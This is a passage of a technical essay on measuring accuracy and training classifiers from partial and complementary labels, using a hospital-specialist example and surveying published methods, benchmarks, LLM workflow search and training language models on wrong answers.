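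This equation forces the two estimates to agree when y equals 1/K, however many mistakes the specialists make. Otherwise they must disagree, unless both equal 1/K. Comparing them is therefore another way of counting the yeses, so their agreement shouldn't add to anyone's confidence.

Counting the yeses is still worthwhile, since it takes no extra work. With 1,000 ten-option questions, the share of yeses has a standard error of about one percentage point, so 14.5% would stand out clearly from the expected 10%, but 9% would not. The check works only on the total, because a lung specialist who says yes to 20% of her questions may be making mistakes, or the hospital may have many lung patients.

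The hospital can estimate the two error rates separately by asking specialists questions with known answers. It should choose these questions deliberately, because only one random question in ten tests whether a specialist recognises her own cases. With about 225 questions of that kind, it could measure a 10% rate of wrong noes with a standard error of two percentage points. That is precise enough here, since assuming 12% instead of 10% changes the corrected accuracy by less than two points. But cases with known answers are probably easier, so the hospital is likely to underestimate the error rates and correct too little.

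### Rejections that favour some options

The formula also fails when every rejection is correct but supervisors choose which wrong option to reject instead of picking one at random. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on a four-option test. Random rejections would expose a third of its errors. If supervisors reject the most plausible wrong answer, they may expose half, because the model tends to choose the same answers, and the estimated accuracy falls to 40%. Rejecting an obviously wrong answer may expose only a tenth of the errors, which raises the estimate to 88%. The *CLImage* workers were closer to the second case, since they tended to reject animal labels for pictures of vehicles.

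If the transition matrix is known, we can correct for such preferences. Wang, Mai and colleagues describe a general version of the accuracy estimate, based on *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018). For each label, the model receives a credit that depends on the label and the model's answer. The credits come from inverting the matrix, and they average 1 over questions the model gets right and 0 over those it gets wrong.

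For example, suppose the possible diagnoses are myocarditis, embolism and panic disorder. When a patient doesn't have myocarditis, supervisors reject myocarditis 90% of the time and the other wrong diagnosis 10% of the time. When the patient does have myocarditis, they reject each of the other two diagnoses half the time. A model that answers "embolism" receives the following credits.

| Label | Credit with these supervisors | Credit with uniform rejections |
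|---|---|---|
| Not myocarditis | 0.56 | 1 |
| Not panic disorder | 5 | 1 |
| Not embolism | −5 | −1 |

The estimate is unbiased, but it now depends heavily on a few labels with large credits. If the matrix also includes the chance that supervisors reject the correct answer, the same method corrects for false labels.

*Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* presents this kind of estimate as a way to choose between models without any ordinary labels. Wang, Mai and colleagues tested this on their human labels by using the estimate to pick a learning rate for each of ten training methods on four datasets. In all 40 cases, the resulting classifier was less accurate than one picked with the same number of ordinary labels. On the ten-class CIFAR labels, accuracy was 3.8 points lower on average. Less informative labels would have caused some drop in accuracy anyway, so the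 experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the workers' mistakes.

### What the published corrections require

Yin and colleagues reply to concerns about unreliable experts by listing existing methods for biased, noisy and multiple complementary labels. They believe these methods would make their framework more robust, but they don't test any of them. Researchers designed the methods mainly for training classifiers, and each needs something a hospital may not have.

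In *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017) estimate the transition matrix by first training a network to predict which complementary label an image will receive. They then give ordinary labels to five or ten easily recognised images from each class and average the network's predictions over those images to get the class's row of the matrix. They state that without such extra information "it is impossible to estimate the transition matrix".

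The method can go wrong even when its assumptions hold. With uniform rejections on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained using the true matrix reached 73% accuracy, but one trained using the estimated matrix reached 43%. When supervisors rejected only three classes for each true class, both classifiers reached 85%. Yu and colleagues also assume that supervisors never reject the correct answer and that which class they reject depends only on the true class.

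*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a transition matrix. Its method needs only the overall frequency of each class, which it uses to calculate how often annotators reject that class when it is wrong. If 5% of patients have panic disorder and specialists rule it out in 19% of all cases, they rule it out in 0.19/0.95, or 20%, of the patients who don't have it. To measure accuracy, the hospital could then count five errors each time the AI diagnoses panic disorder in a patient for whom specialists ruled it out. If the frequencies are unknown, software can estimate them from the partial labels, provided that a recognisable group of patients practically never has the disease.

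This correction suits a hospital that didn't record how often it asked each specialist. But it assumes that every rejection is correct and that annotators are equally likely to reject a class in every case where it is wrong. A psychiatrist will probably rule out panic disorder more readily for a patient with an obvious stomach complaint than for one who is frightened and breathless. If most of the model's false diagnoses of panic disorder are in frightened, breathless patients, fewer than 20% of them will be hits, and the model's estimated accuracy will be too high.

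Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama (2022), in *Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions*, derive conditions under which noise from false rejections doesn't affect a training loss (the score that training tries to minimise). The shrinkage formula suggests why. Uniform noise moves every model's accuracy score towards what guessing would get but leaves the best model in first place, and training only has to find that model. Measuring accuracy requires the score itself, which a robust loss doesn't restore. Even in training, a loss of this type did badly on real mistakes. In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Wang, Mai and colleagues, it reached 59% accuracy with clean artificial labels and 20% with human ones.

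### Mistakes that specialists share with the model

Specialists and models may well find the same cases hard, and then correcting for false rejections can itself cause errors. In the earlier example, specialists reject 10% of their own cases, there are ten options, and the model is 80% accurate. If all the false rejections fall on questions that the model also gets wrong, they produce no false hits, and the uncorrected estimate is almost exactly right. Correcting for a 10% rate of false rejections would raise the estimate to 89%.

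Wrong yeses are more dangerous when they match the model's answers. Consider 1,000 four-option questions, of which the model gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The responsible specialist would reject 200 of the wrong answers and accept the other 200, perhaps because the disease looks exactly like one in her specialty. The specialists make no other mistakes, so on each of these last 200 questions two of the four would say yes.

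If the hospital asks one random specialist per question, it gets about 700 "no" answers. Only the second group of questions can produce hits, and a quarter of those questions do, for a total of 50 hits. The estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 50/700, or 79%, while the true accuracy is 60%.

The hospital would notice that it had too many yeses, 300 instead of 250, and that the yeses gave an accuracy of only 67%. But it would get the same counts from a model with 79% accuracy and specialists who wrongly accept 6.7% of other people's cases at random. If the hospital believed that explanation, it would sensibly distrust the yeses and rely on the noes, which would again give 79%.

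The hospital can correct for independent mistakes because it needs only their rates, which it can measure on other questions. For shared mistakes, it also needs to know how often the specialists and this particular model err in the same direction on the same questions. It can learn this from questions with known answers only if they include cases of the same kind and the model answers them too.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* addresses the related problem of evaluators who give unreliable feedback because they misunderstand what an AI system did. It proposes modelling their beliefs to interpret the feedback better, and analyses when ambiguity remains. A hospital that tried this would need evidence other than the labels to tell which cases mislead its specialists.

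Overlapping specialties can have the same effect without any error of medical judgement. Cardiologists also treat some embolisms, so a cardiologist asked "is this in your field?" might say yes to one. If the hospital records that answer as "myocarditis", it will miss the errors of a model that confuses the two conditions. Asking "is it myocarditis?" avoids this. If specialists still can't separate two options, the hospital can merge them, but it will no longer measure whether the model tells them apart. Yin and colleagues suggest methods for multiple complementary labels, which can use several rejections of one question but can't supply a rejection that nobody gave.

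A more laborious check is to ask all four specialists about a random sample of questions, which requires 400 answers for 100 questions. In the blind-spot example, 20% of the sample would get two yeses. On the other 80%, the single yes is correct, and the model matches it 75% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore between 60%, if it is wrong on every question with two yeses, and 80%, if it is right on all of them. The hospital also learns which cases to follow up.

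But suppose that, on those 200 questions, the specialist responsible for the correct answer also wrongly says no. Each question then gets exactly one yes, for the model's wrong answer. The share of yeses is 25%, the yeses and the noes both give an accuracy estimate of 80%, and asking all four specialists reveals no disagreement. Perfect specialists would give the same answers about a model that really was right 80% of the time.

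## Training a classifier on partial labels

A hospital can also use its specialists' labels to train a model. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a label. With ordinary labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%. With a candidate set, we don't know which of the model's probabilities to put into the formula, because we don't know which candidate is right.

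### Scoring one candidate set

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 to the answers A, B, C and D, and the label is the candidate set {A, B, C}. The cross-entropy is 0.69 if A is right, 1.61 if B is right and 2.30 if C is right. Researchers have combined these three values into a single loss in several ways. The last column of the table gives the probabilities that one training step pulls the model towards.

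| Loss | Calculation | Value | Pull on A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | (0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30)/3 | 1.54 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 |
| Minimum | smallest of the three | 0.69 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Total probability | −ln(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125, 0 |
| Progressive reweighting | 0.625 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 1.61 + 0.125 × 2.30 | 1.12 | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125, 0 |

The averaged loss treats all the candidates as equally likely, so training lowers the model's probability for A from 50% to 33%, even though nothing in the label counts against A.

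The minimum loss counts only the candidate label to which the model already gives the highest probability. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* because only the true label should shape the classifier. But if the model initially favours a wrong candidate, this loss pushes it further towards that label, and they warn that the mistake can last until the end of training.

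The paper's practical algorithm, PRODEN, is more cautious and starts by weighting the candidates equally. After that, it weights each candidate by its share of the total probability the model assigns to the candidate set. Here, the weights are 0.5/0.8, 0.2/0.8 and 0.1/0.8.

These weights come from the model itself, but they help because the model learns from similar cases with different labels. Suppose a large group of similar patients all have disease A, and each label rules out one of the other three diseases at random. A is then in every set, and B, C and D are each in two-thirds of them. A model that fits equal weights exactly will give A a probability of 33% and the others 22% each. A's higher probability raises its weight in the next round, which raises its probability again. If the model fits the new weights exactly every time, A's probability rises from 33% to 43%, 53% and 63% over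 the next three rounds, and continues towards 100%.

If every set contained both A and B, though, PRODEN couldn't determine which was correct. Their weights would keep the same ratio in every round, so whichever label the model rated more likely at the start would stay ahead.

Lv, Xu and colleagues compared PRODEN with three variants, all of which did worse. One never updated the weights, and another put all the weight on the leading candidate at once. The third updated the weights only every 100 passes through the data, so it overfit the early, inaccurate weights. On a collection of newsgroup posts where each wrong label had a 70% chance of being added to the set, the third variant reached 52% accuracy and PRODEN reached 65%.

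The total-probability loss comes from *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020). With cross-entropy, it always trains the classifier in the same way as progressive reweighting, except that PRODEN takes its weights from the previous pass. This is because the slope of −ln(p_A + p_B + p_C) is the average of the slopes of the three separate losses, weighted as in PRODEN.

### When the losses lead to the right classifier

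A training method is consistent if, with unlimited partial labels, it finds the same classifier as training on unlimited ordinary labels would. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* calls this classifier consistency and distinguishes it from a stronger property, risk consistency. A loss is risk-consistent if its average over partial labels equals the ordinary loss for every classifier.

Lv, Xu and colleagues proved that the minimum loss is classifier-consistent under three conditions. Each input must have one certain answer, the ambiguity degree must be below 1, and the underlying loss must be cross-entropy or squared error. The first condition is a problem in medicine. If 60% of patients with the same symptoms have one disease and 40% have another, the theorem doesn't apply.

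The total-probability loss allows for uncertain answers but assumes more about the supervisor. With four options, seven candidate sets include A but leave out at least one other option, and the proof assumes that each of these sets is equally likely when A is right. Under this assumption, the model in the example predicts the set {A, B, C} with probability 0.8/7, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, up to an additive constant. The calculation also works under the weaker assumption that a set is equally likely whichever of its members is right, as long as the sets can still identify the answer.

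People may well break this assumption too. Suppose doctors give the set {A, B} for 90% of patients with A but only 10% of patients with B. The label is then strong evidence for A, which the total-probability loss does not account for. A developer who knows the transition matrix can use −ln(0.9p_A + 0.1p_B) instead. This is Yu and colleagues' forward correction, which uses the matrix to convert the model's probabilities for answers into probabilities for labels.

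*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* also derives a risk-consistent method, assuming equally likely sets, which is the same procedure as PRODEN. The proof uses weights based on the true probabilities of the answers, but the algorithm has to use the model's own estimates, which may be poor early in training.

The case for averaging is stronger than the example suggests. *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that averaging works under mild assumptions if the loss for each candidate is bounded, meaning that it can't grow beyond some limit. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so a model that gives C almost no probability gets a very large loss even when C is wrong. A simple bounded loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the candidate. Its average in the example is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73, and the model can move probability from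 B to A without changing the average. The result also covers some kinds of label noise, where the set leaves out the right answer.

Wen, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning*, dropped the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to appear in the set. If the right answer is "dog", for example, "cat" can appear more often than "truck". Their loss adds a penalty for giving high scores to answers outside the set, and a setting, β, controls the size of the penalty. With β at 0, the loss includes the averaged and minimum losses as special cases. Based on their analysis, they recommend a β of 1 or 2, because without the penalty the loss can reward high scores for wrong answers that often appear in the sets.

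### An unbiased loss that goes wrong

Complementary labels allow a different approach, based on the same idea as the accuracy formula. Let ℓ₁ to ℓ_K be the cross-entropies that the model would get if each of the K answers were the right one, and let L be their sum. If answer y is right and supervisors reject the wrong answers evenly, the average cross-entropy of the rejected option is (L − ℓ_y)/(K−1). Rearranging this gives

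ℓ_y = L − (K−1) × (average cross-entropy of the rejected option).

For a question where the supervisor rejected option r, the developer can therefore use L − (K−1)ℓ_r as the loss. On average it equals the ordinary loss, so it is unbiased. (Putting in 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, in place of cross-entropy, gives the earlier formula for the error rate.)

Suppose the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01, and the first answer is right. The four cross-entropies are 0.36, 1.61, 2.41 and 4.61, which add up to 8.98. If the supervisor rejects the second answer, the estimated loss is 8.98 − 3 × 1.61, or 4.2. It is 1.8 if she rejects the third and −4.8 if she rejects the fourth. These average 0.36, the true loss.

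Cross-entropy can't be negative, so −4.8 makes sense only as part of that average. But each training question usually has just one label. If the label rules out the fourth answer, the model can lower its loss by cutting that answer's probability. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss from −4.8 to about −14, and the loss has no lower limit. A large network can do this for each training question separately while learning almost nothing that applies to new questions.

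Wang, Mai and colleagues describe two fixes from the researchers who proposed the unbiased loss. The first skips a batch of examples when the batch's estimated loss is negative. The second reverses the direction of training when any class's part of the loss is negative.

A simpler remedy is to accept a biased estimate and use the loss −ln(1 − p_r), where p_r is the probability of the rejected option. In the example this is 0.01. The loss can't fall below zero, so once p_r is close to zero, lowering it further barely reduces the loss. This is the total-probability loss with the other three answers as candidates. Forward correction under the uniform assumption gives the same loss, apart from a constant, and a method called SCL-NL also uses it. In the experiments of Wang, Mai and colleagues on CIFAR-10, forward correction and SCL-NL both reached 64% with clean artificial labels and 35% with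 human ones, as expected if their losses are equivalent.

### Results with labels from people

PLENCH, the benchmark that Wang, Wu and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, compares 27 algorithms. They ran 26 of them on their CIFAR-10 labels from Mechanical Turk, leaving out one that needed too much memory. The table gives percent accuracy for a ResNet, a type of image network. One column uses the pooled labels of all ten workers, and the other uses the largest single set for each image, which often leaves out the true class.

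| Training method | Pooled sets | Largest single set |
|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86 | 75 |
| DIRK, a more elaborate recent method | 86 | 80 |
| Total-probability loss | 81 | 72 |
| Averaged bounded loss | 74 | 75 |
| Leveraged weighted loss | 55 | 60 |
| Unbiased loss with reversal below zero | 38 | 34 |
| Unbiased loss with stopping below zero | 31 | 33 |

The methods with the strongest theoretical guarantees did badly. The unbiased loss is risk-consistent under uniform rejections, but even its repaired versions performed far worse than PRODEN, which was published without such a guarantee. The leveraged weighted loss is based on a more general assumption than the total-probability loss but was 26 points less accurate on the pooled sets.

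Experiments in *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* suggest that the unbiased loss failed because it wrongly assumes supervisors generate candidate sets evenly. The repaired versions deal with negative losses but keep this assumption. With evenly generated candidate sets on CIFAR-10, both repaired versions reached 72% accuracy, not far behind the 79% of progressive reweighting. With sets that strongly favoured some combinations, they fell to 32% and 42%, while progressive reweighting still reached 68%. Human candidate sets are also uneven, and the repaired versions did about as badly on them.

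PRODEN's five-point lead over the total-probability loss is harder to explain, since the two methods have almost the same gradient. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* found a smaller gap of two or three points on CIFAR-10 and attributes it to a tighter error bound and to the good probability estimates of deep networks. PRODEN's delay in updating its weights, or other details of training, may matter more.

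False labels change the ranking. PRODEN loses 11 points when it has to use the largest single set, while the averaged bounded loss stays at about 75% and catches up with it. This fits the theory of Lv, Liu and colleagues, who also found in experiments that such a loss could beat PRODEN when sets sometimes left out the true label. They suggest using an averaged bounded loss for the first few passes and then switching to a method like PRODEN, which needs sensible weights from those passes.

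The table is not enough to pick a best algorithm. DIRK led by five points on the largest single sets with a ResNet, but with another network, a DenseNet, it reached 70%, behind PRODEN at 73%. EXP did no better than guessing on the pooled sets but reached 64% on the single sets. Two of the three algorithms designed for false labels, ALIM and PiCO+, were less accurate than PRODEN on the single sets, where false labels are common. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found two earlier papers that ranked the same algorithms quite differently on the same data with the same type of network, presumably because of small differences in how they split the data and chose settings.

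Complementary labels give less information than the pooled sets, and human mistakes damage them more. Wang, Mai and colleagues trained networks on one human complementary label per image and on evenly spread artificial ones. The results below are for forward correction with the uniform assumption, in percent.

| Images | Artificial rejections | Human rejections | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
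| CIFAR, 10 classes | 64 | 35 | 83 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 22 | 8 | 64 |

Ten-class accuracy fell by 29 points even though only 3.9% of the human labels were false. As the earlier calculation showed, errors at this rate can remove about three-quarters of the information in a rejection.

Wang, Mai and colleagues removed properties of the human labels one at a time to find out which one lowered accuracy. They first drew new labels at random from the human transition matrix, so that a label depended on the image's class but not on the image itself. This barely changed the accuracy. They then deleted false labels from the human data. Accuracy rose as they deleted more, and most of the gap had closed by the end. The remaining difference was that people rejected some wrong classes more often than others. This had little effect on the best accuracy, but it made the networks more likely to overfit.

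Knowing the matrix can help more when there are more classes. Giving forward correction the true matrix raised its accuracy on human labels from 35% to 38% with ten classes and from 8% to 20% with twenty. A hospital would have to estimate the matrix, so it might gain less.

Collecting more labels helped, but clean labels helped more. With all three human labels for each image and the true matrix, forward correction reached 50% on the ten classes. One clean artificial label per image gave 64%. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from preventing mistakes, for example by paying more for careful answers, than from collecting more labels.

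Losses designed for false labels have so far worked mainly on artificial mistakes. When Wang, Mai and colleagues added evenly distributed errors to artificial labels, one such loss reached 41%, ahead of the other methods they tried, compared with the 20% on human labels mentioned earlier. These losses seem to be affected by which classes people confuse, so passing a test with random errors is not enough reason to trust one for oversight.

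### Choosing settings without an answer key

Developers also choose settings that the loss doesn't determine, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model) and when to stop training. They usually try several options and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Researchers who study partial labels often use ordinary labels for this comparison.

The 35% for human rejections depends on ordinary labels, because Wang, Mai and colleagues held out a tenth of the images and used their ordinary labels to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. The stopping point alone can make a large difference. With one human label per image and the true matrix, forward correction reached 39% at its best point but fell to 29% by the end of training.

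To choose the learning rate using complementary labels alone, they tried both the unbiased accuracy estimate described earlier and a score for how well the model predicts which option a supervisor will reject. On human labels, the better of the two for each method and dataset gave accuracy at most about 5 points lower than choosing the rate with ordinary labels. On clean artificial labels, the gap was as large as 12 points, perhaps because a poor learning rate lowers accuracy more when a good one would have worked well.

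These figures understate the problem, because a developer would need ordinary labels to find out which of the two scores is better. A developer who always used the unbiased estimate would have lost up to 11 points on the human labels. Using the score based on predicting rejections would have lost at most about 5 points, but that score wasn't consistently better.

Pooled candidate sets are easier to use for this purpose. As described earlier, choosing by the covering rate cost at most 2.6 points.

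A published accuracy is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a hospital that has no confirmed diagnoses. A hospital with a few hundred may gain more by training on them than by using them to tune the method's settings, especially if there are few settings to tune. It would still need to set some aside to measure the finished model's accuracy.

### A hundred classes

A network learns very little about 100 classes from random rejections, even when every label is true. With the short, fixed lists described earlier, Mai and colleagues raised the accuracy of forward correction from 5.5% to 47% on CIFAR-100, and from 4% to 32% on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. They measured about 2.1 bits of information per label on CIFAR-100, out of the 6.6 needed to identify a class.

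The training method must be able to use such uneven labels. The unbiased loss with reversal stayed at about 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the same as guessing, and on ten classes the new labels lowered its accuracy from 57% to 46%. This is probably because the method inverts an estimated transition matrix, and inverting an uneven matrix can turn small errors into large ones.

An experiment by Mai and colleagues confirms that the annotator's choice adds almost nothing when the true class determines which list the annotator sees. On a 20-class dataset, forward correction reached 69% when a vision-language model chose from the lists and 70% when the choices were random.

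In the practical version, where each list belongs to a group of similar images, accuracy depends heavily on the grouping. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 47% with 100 groups and 37% with 150. The method also needs five ordinary labels per class to estimate the transition matrix, which comes to 500 labels for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

One result does favour rejections. Mai and colleagues asked the same vision-language model to name the class of each image and trained a network on its answers. This gave 36% on CIFAR-100, ten points less than training on its rejections. Rejecting one of four was evidently easier for the model than naming one class out of 100. But the network trained on rejections also benefited from the grouping and the 500 ordinary labels. The main experiments don't include the natural comparison, a classifier built from the groups and those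 500 labels without any rejections.

No people took part in these experiments, and Mai and colleagues describe collecting labels from people as an important next step.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the classifiers above learned only from the partially labelled images. A model that has already learned something about the inputs needs less information from the labels, because it can identify similar cases.

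Fuchs and Klein (2025), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning*, use unlabelled data to help identify the true label among the candidates. Their network first learns to compress and reconstruct the inputs without labels, and may learn features such as wings or tyres in the process. It then estimates how likely an image would be if each candidate label were true. If the candidates are "bird" and "car", an image with wings is more likely under "bird". Fuchs and Klein argue that this is more principled than the minimum loss or reweighting, because it directly estimates the probability that each candidate label is true. They report better accuracy than nine other methods in most of their tests.

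Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels*, start from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. They leave CLIP unchanged and train only a short prompt, a set of numbers that goes into CLIP's text encoder with each class name. They combine two methods to choose a training label from each candidate set.

One method narrows an image's candidate labels by counting how often each appears in its own label set and those of similar images. Suppose an image has the candidates {A, B}, and the three images that CLIP finds most similar have {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, E}. A makes up half of the eight labels in these four sets, and B makes up an eighth. If the threshold is 20%, the method removes B and keeps A.

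The other method labels a whole batch of images together. It assigns labels that CLIP scores as plausible, but requires the total assigned to each class to match how often that class appears in the batch's candidate sets. This prevents the model from giving too many images the same label. Training then uses the labels chosen by both methods. Zhao and colleagues report that the combination beat all the methods they compared it with on eight datasets, including textures, aircraft and satellite images.

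All the candidate sets in these tests were artificial, and every set contained the right answer. Some were harder than random sets because an image network had filled them with the classes most similar to the true one. These harder sets are closer to the diagnoses a specialist would hesitate between, but they leave out cases where the specialist wrongly excludes the right diagnosis.

Voting by similar cases also works only if their candidate labels differ. It can't settle the earlier tie between embolism and panic disorder, because the most similar patients will have the same two candidate diagnoses.

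## Steering language models and agents with partial labels

Developers usually steer a language model by scoring its outputs. They can use the scores to choose between ways of running the model, or to change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Yin and colleagues used complementary labels only to choose between ways of running a model. Other researchers' experiments on learning from wrong answers give some idea of what to expect from using complementary labels to change the weights.

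### Searching for a better workflow

A workflow is a program that calls a language model several times, for example to draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. ADAS and AFlow design workflows automatically. A language model proposes a workflow, the system scores it on a set of validation questions, and the model uses the results to propose another. The score is normally accuracy against an answer key. Yin and colleagues replaced it with a score based on complementary labels, which they generated from the key. They tried both the raw score q (the share of rejected options that a workflow's answers avoid) and the accuracy estimate calculated from q. They then took the workflow with the highest validation score and measured its accuracy on separate test questions.

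The table gives test accuracy in percent. Math-MC is the five-option version of the MATH benchmark.

| Benchmark | Validation / test questions | ADAS, raw | ADAS, corrected | AFlow, raw | AFlow, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 88 / 458 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Math-MC | 120 / 800 | 88.1 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| Medical Abstracts | 120 / 800 | 61.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 |

Yin and colleagues call this "agentic training", but the search changes only the program around the model, not the model's weights. They report that both systems beat seven hand-designed workflows on all three benchmarks. (GPT-5-nano alone scored 59.5% on GPQA in their measurement experiments, so the workflows presumably ran on a weaker model.)

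### How much the labels contributed

The scores were very noisy when each validation question had one complementary label. For a workflow with 45% accuracy on 88 four-option questions, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 12 points with complementary labels and 5 points with ordinary labels. On 120 five-option questions with complementary labels, the standard error is 6.5 points at 87% accuracy and 10 points at 68%.

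Choosing the highest of many noisy scores mostly selects for luck. Suppose a search on GPQA produces 30 workflows whose true accuracies average 45%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the errors in their scores are independent. The best workflow probably has a true accuracy of about 51%. With partial labels, however, the workflow with the highest score will have, on average, an estimated accuracy of 71% and a true accuracy of 46%. With ordinary labels, its estimated accuracy would be 57% and its true accuracy 48%. A real search should do somewhat better, because workflows that give similar answers to the same questions share some of the error. AFlow scored each workflow three times, which averages out variation in the model's answers but not the error from having so few labels, unless each run used new ones.

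The number of labels per question is unclear here too. If each validation question had all K−1 labels, the search effectively had access to the correct answers, and the experiment didn't test weak supervision.

Correcting the raw scores should not change which workflow ranks first, because on the same labels a workflow with a higher raw score q always has a higher corrected score. Yet on GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with the raw score and 42.4% with the corrected one. Yin and colleagues attribute this gap to the correction amplifying noise, which does more harm when the signal is weak. But the correction also multiplies the real differences between workflows by K−1, so the workflows are no harder to tell apart.

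More likely, the two results differ because they come from separate searches that happened to propose different workflows. The model that proposes workflows might also propose different ones when given a score of 82% than when given the equivalent corrected score of 45%. Chance on the test set also contributes, since the difference between two accuracies measured on 458 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The two ADAS results differ by 4 to 6 points on each of the three benchmarks, and the search using the corrected score did better on only one. Learning much about either score would take several searches with each.

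In their main comparison, Yin and colleagues report whichever score variant did better, which gives each search system two chances to beat the hand-designed workflows. The comparison also doesn't isolate what the labels contributed, because a language model that proposes many workflows might find a good one even if the scores were random. A search scored with ordinary labels and another scored with shuffled labels would help to isolate that contribution, but the paper reports neither.

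Yin and colleagues also cite the structure of the winning workflows as evidence that the labels shaped how the systems reach decisions. For Medical Abstracts, the ADAS workflow lists the key medical principles in an abstract before classifying it. The AFlow workflow writes a review, generates several candidate answers and selects the most consistent one. However, two of the hand-designed workflows already use similar ideas. One prompts the model for general principles before it answers, and another takes a vote over several answers. The language model could easily have proposed such designs whatever the labels were.

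### What replaces a rejected answer

Outside multiple choice, "this answer is wrong" is a complementary label that leaves a vast number of other candidates. If training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, the probability of other answers must rise, and the label doesn't specify which ones.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Excluding A and rescaling the rest leaves B with 60% and C with 40%, so the model's earlier probabilities determine what replaces A. Accuracy doubles if either B or C is right, but if C is right, the model also gives the wrong answer B twice as often as before. If the right answer is one the model almost never gives, rejecting A barely improves accuracy.

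Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a rejected answer gradually. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the alternatives. A model computes a number called a logit for each option, then converts the logits into probabilities. Penalising a wrong option with probability p lowers its logit in proportion to p(1−p) and raises every other option's logit in proportion to that option's probability. In the example, one fairly large step would change the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 41%, 36% and 23%. The ratio of B to C rises from 1.50 to 1.58, so this kind of training favours the likelier of the remaining options slightly more than plain exclusion does.

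A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the penalty applies to each one. It pushes a token with a probability of 99% only about 1/25 as hard as a token with a probability of 50%. Penalising a wrong solution therefore does little damage to its grammar and routine steps, because the model was nearly certain about them.

### Training on wrong answers only

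Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from MATH. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked their final answers. One condition used only the wrong solutions and lowered their probability, while another used only the right ones and raised their probability. GRPO, a standard method, uses both and compares each solution with the average for its problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model answered correctly in at least one attempt.

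| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong solutions alone did almost as well as GRPO with one attempt, and better with 256. Zhu and colleagues attribute the second result to diversity. Rewarding right solutions concentrates probability on the few that the model happened to find, while penalising wrong ones leaves the alternatives open. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to one to three problems.)

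The result is less surprising given that the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1. Lowering the total probability of wrong answers therefore raises the total probability of right ones. With unlimited samples, the two kinds of training would push the model in the same direction, but they differ in practice because each update uses only a few sampled answers.

This suggests that learning from errors should work better for more accurate models. If each sampled answer changes the model by a similar amount, the noise in an update depends on how many answers contribute to it. A model with accuracy A then needs about (1−A)/A times as many samples to learn from its errors as from its successes. This ratio is below 1 when accuracy is above 50%, but it is 1.5 at 40% accuracy and 66 at 1.5%. When almost every answer is wrong, penalising them one by one mostly shifts probability to other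 wrong answers.

Experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) roughly fit this pattern. They trained two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on mathematics and on logic puzzles. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and on SynLogic puzzles.

| Model and task | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
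|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Both models almost always got the puzzles wrong at first. Training on wrong answers to them achieved nothing, while training on the rare right ones helped a lot. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning from wrong answers works only where the model is already strong. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, but it gained 4.4 points there from wrong answers alone, compared with 6.1 from right and wrong answers together. The dividing line seems less sharp than they conclude, and a model that is right a third of the time may be strong enough to learn from wrong answers.

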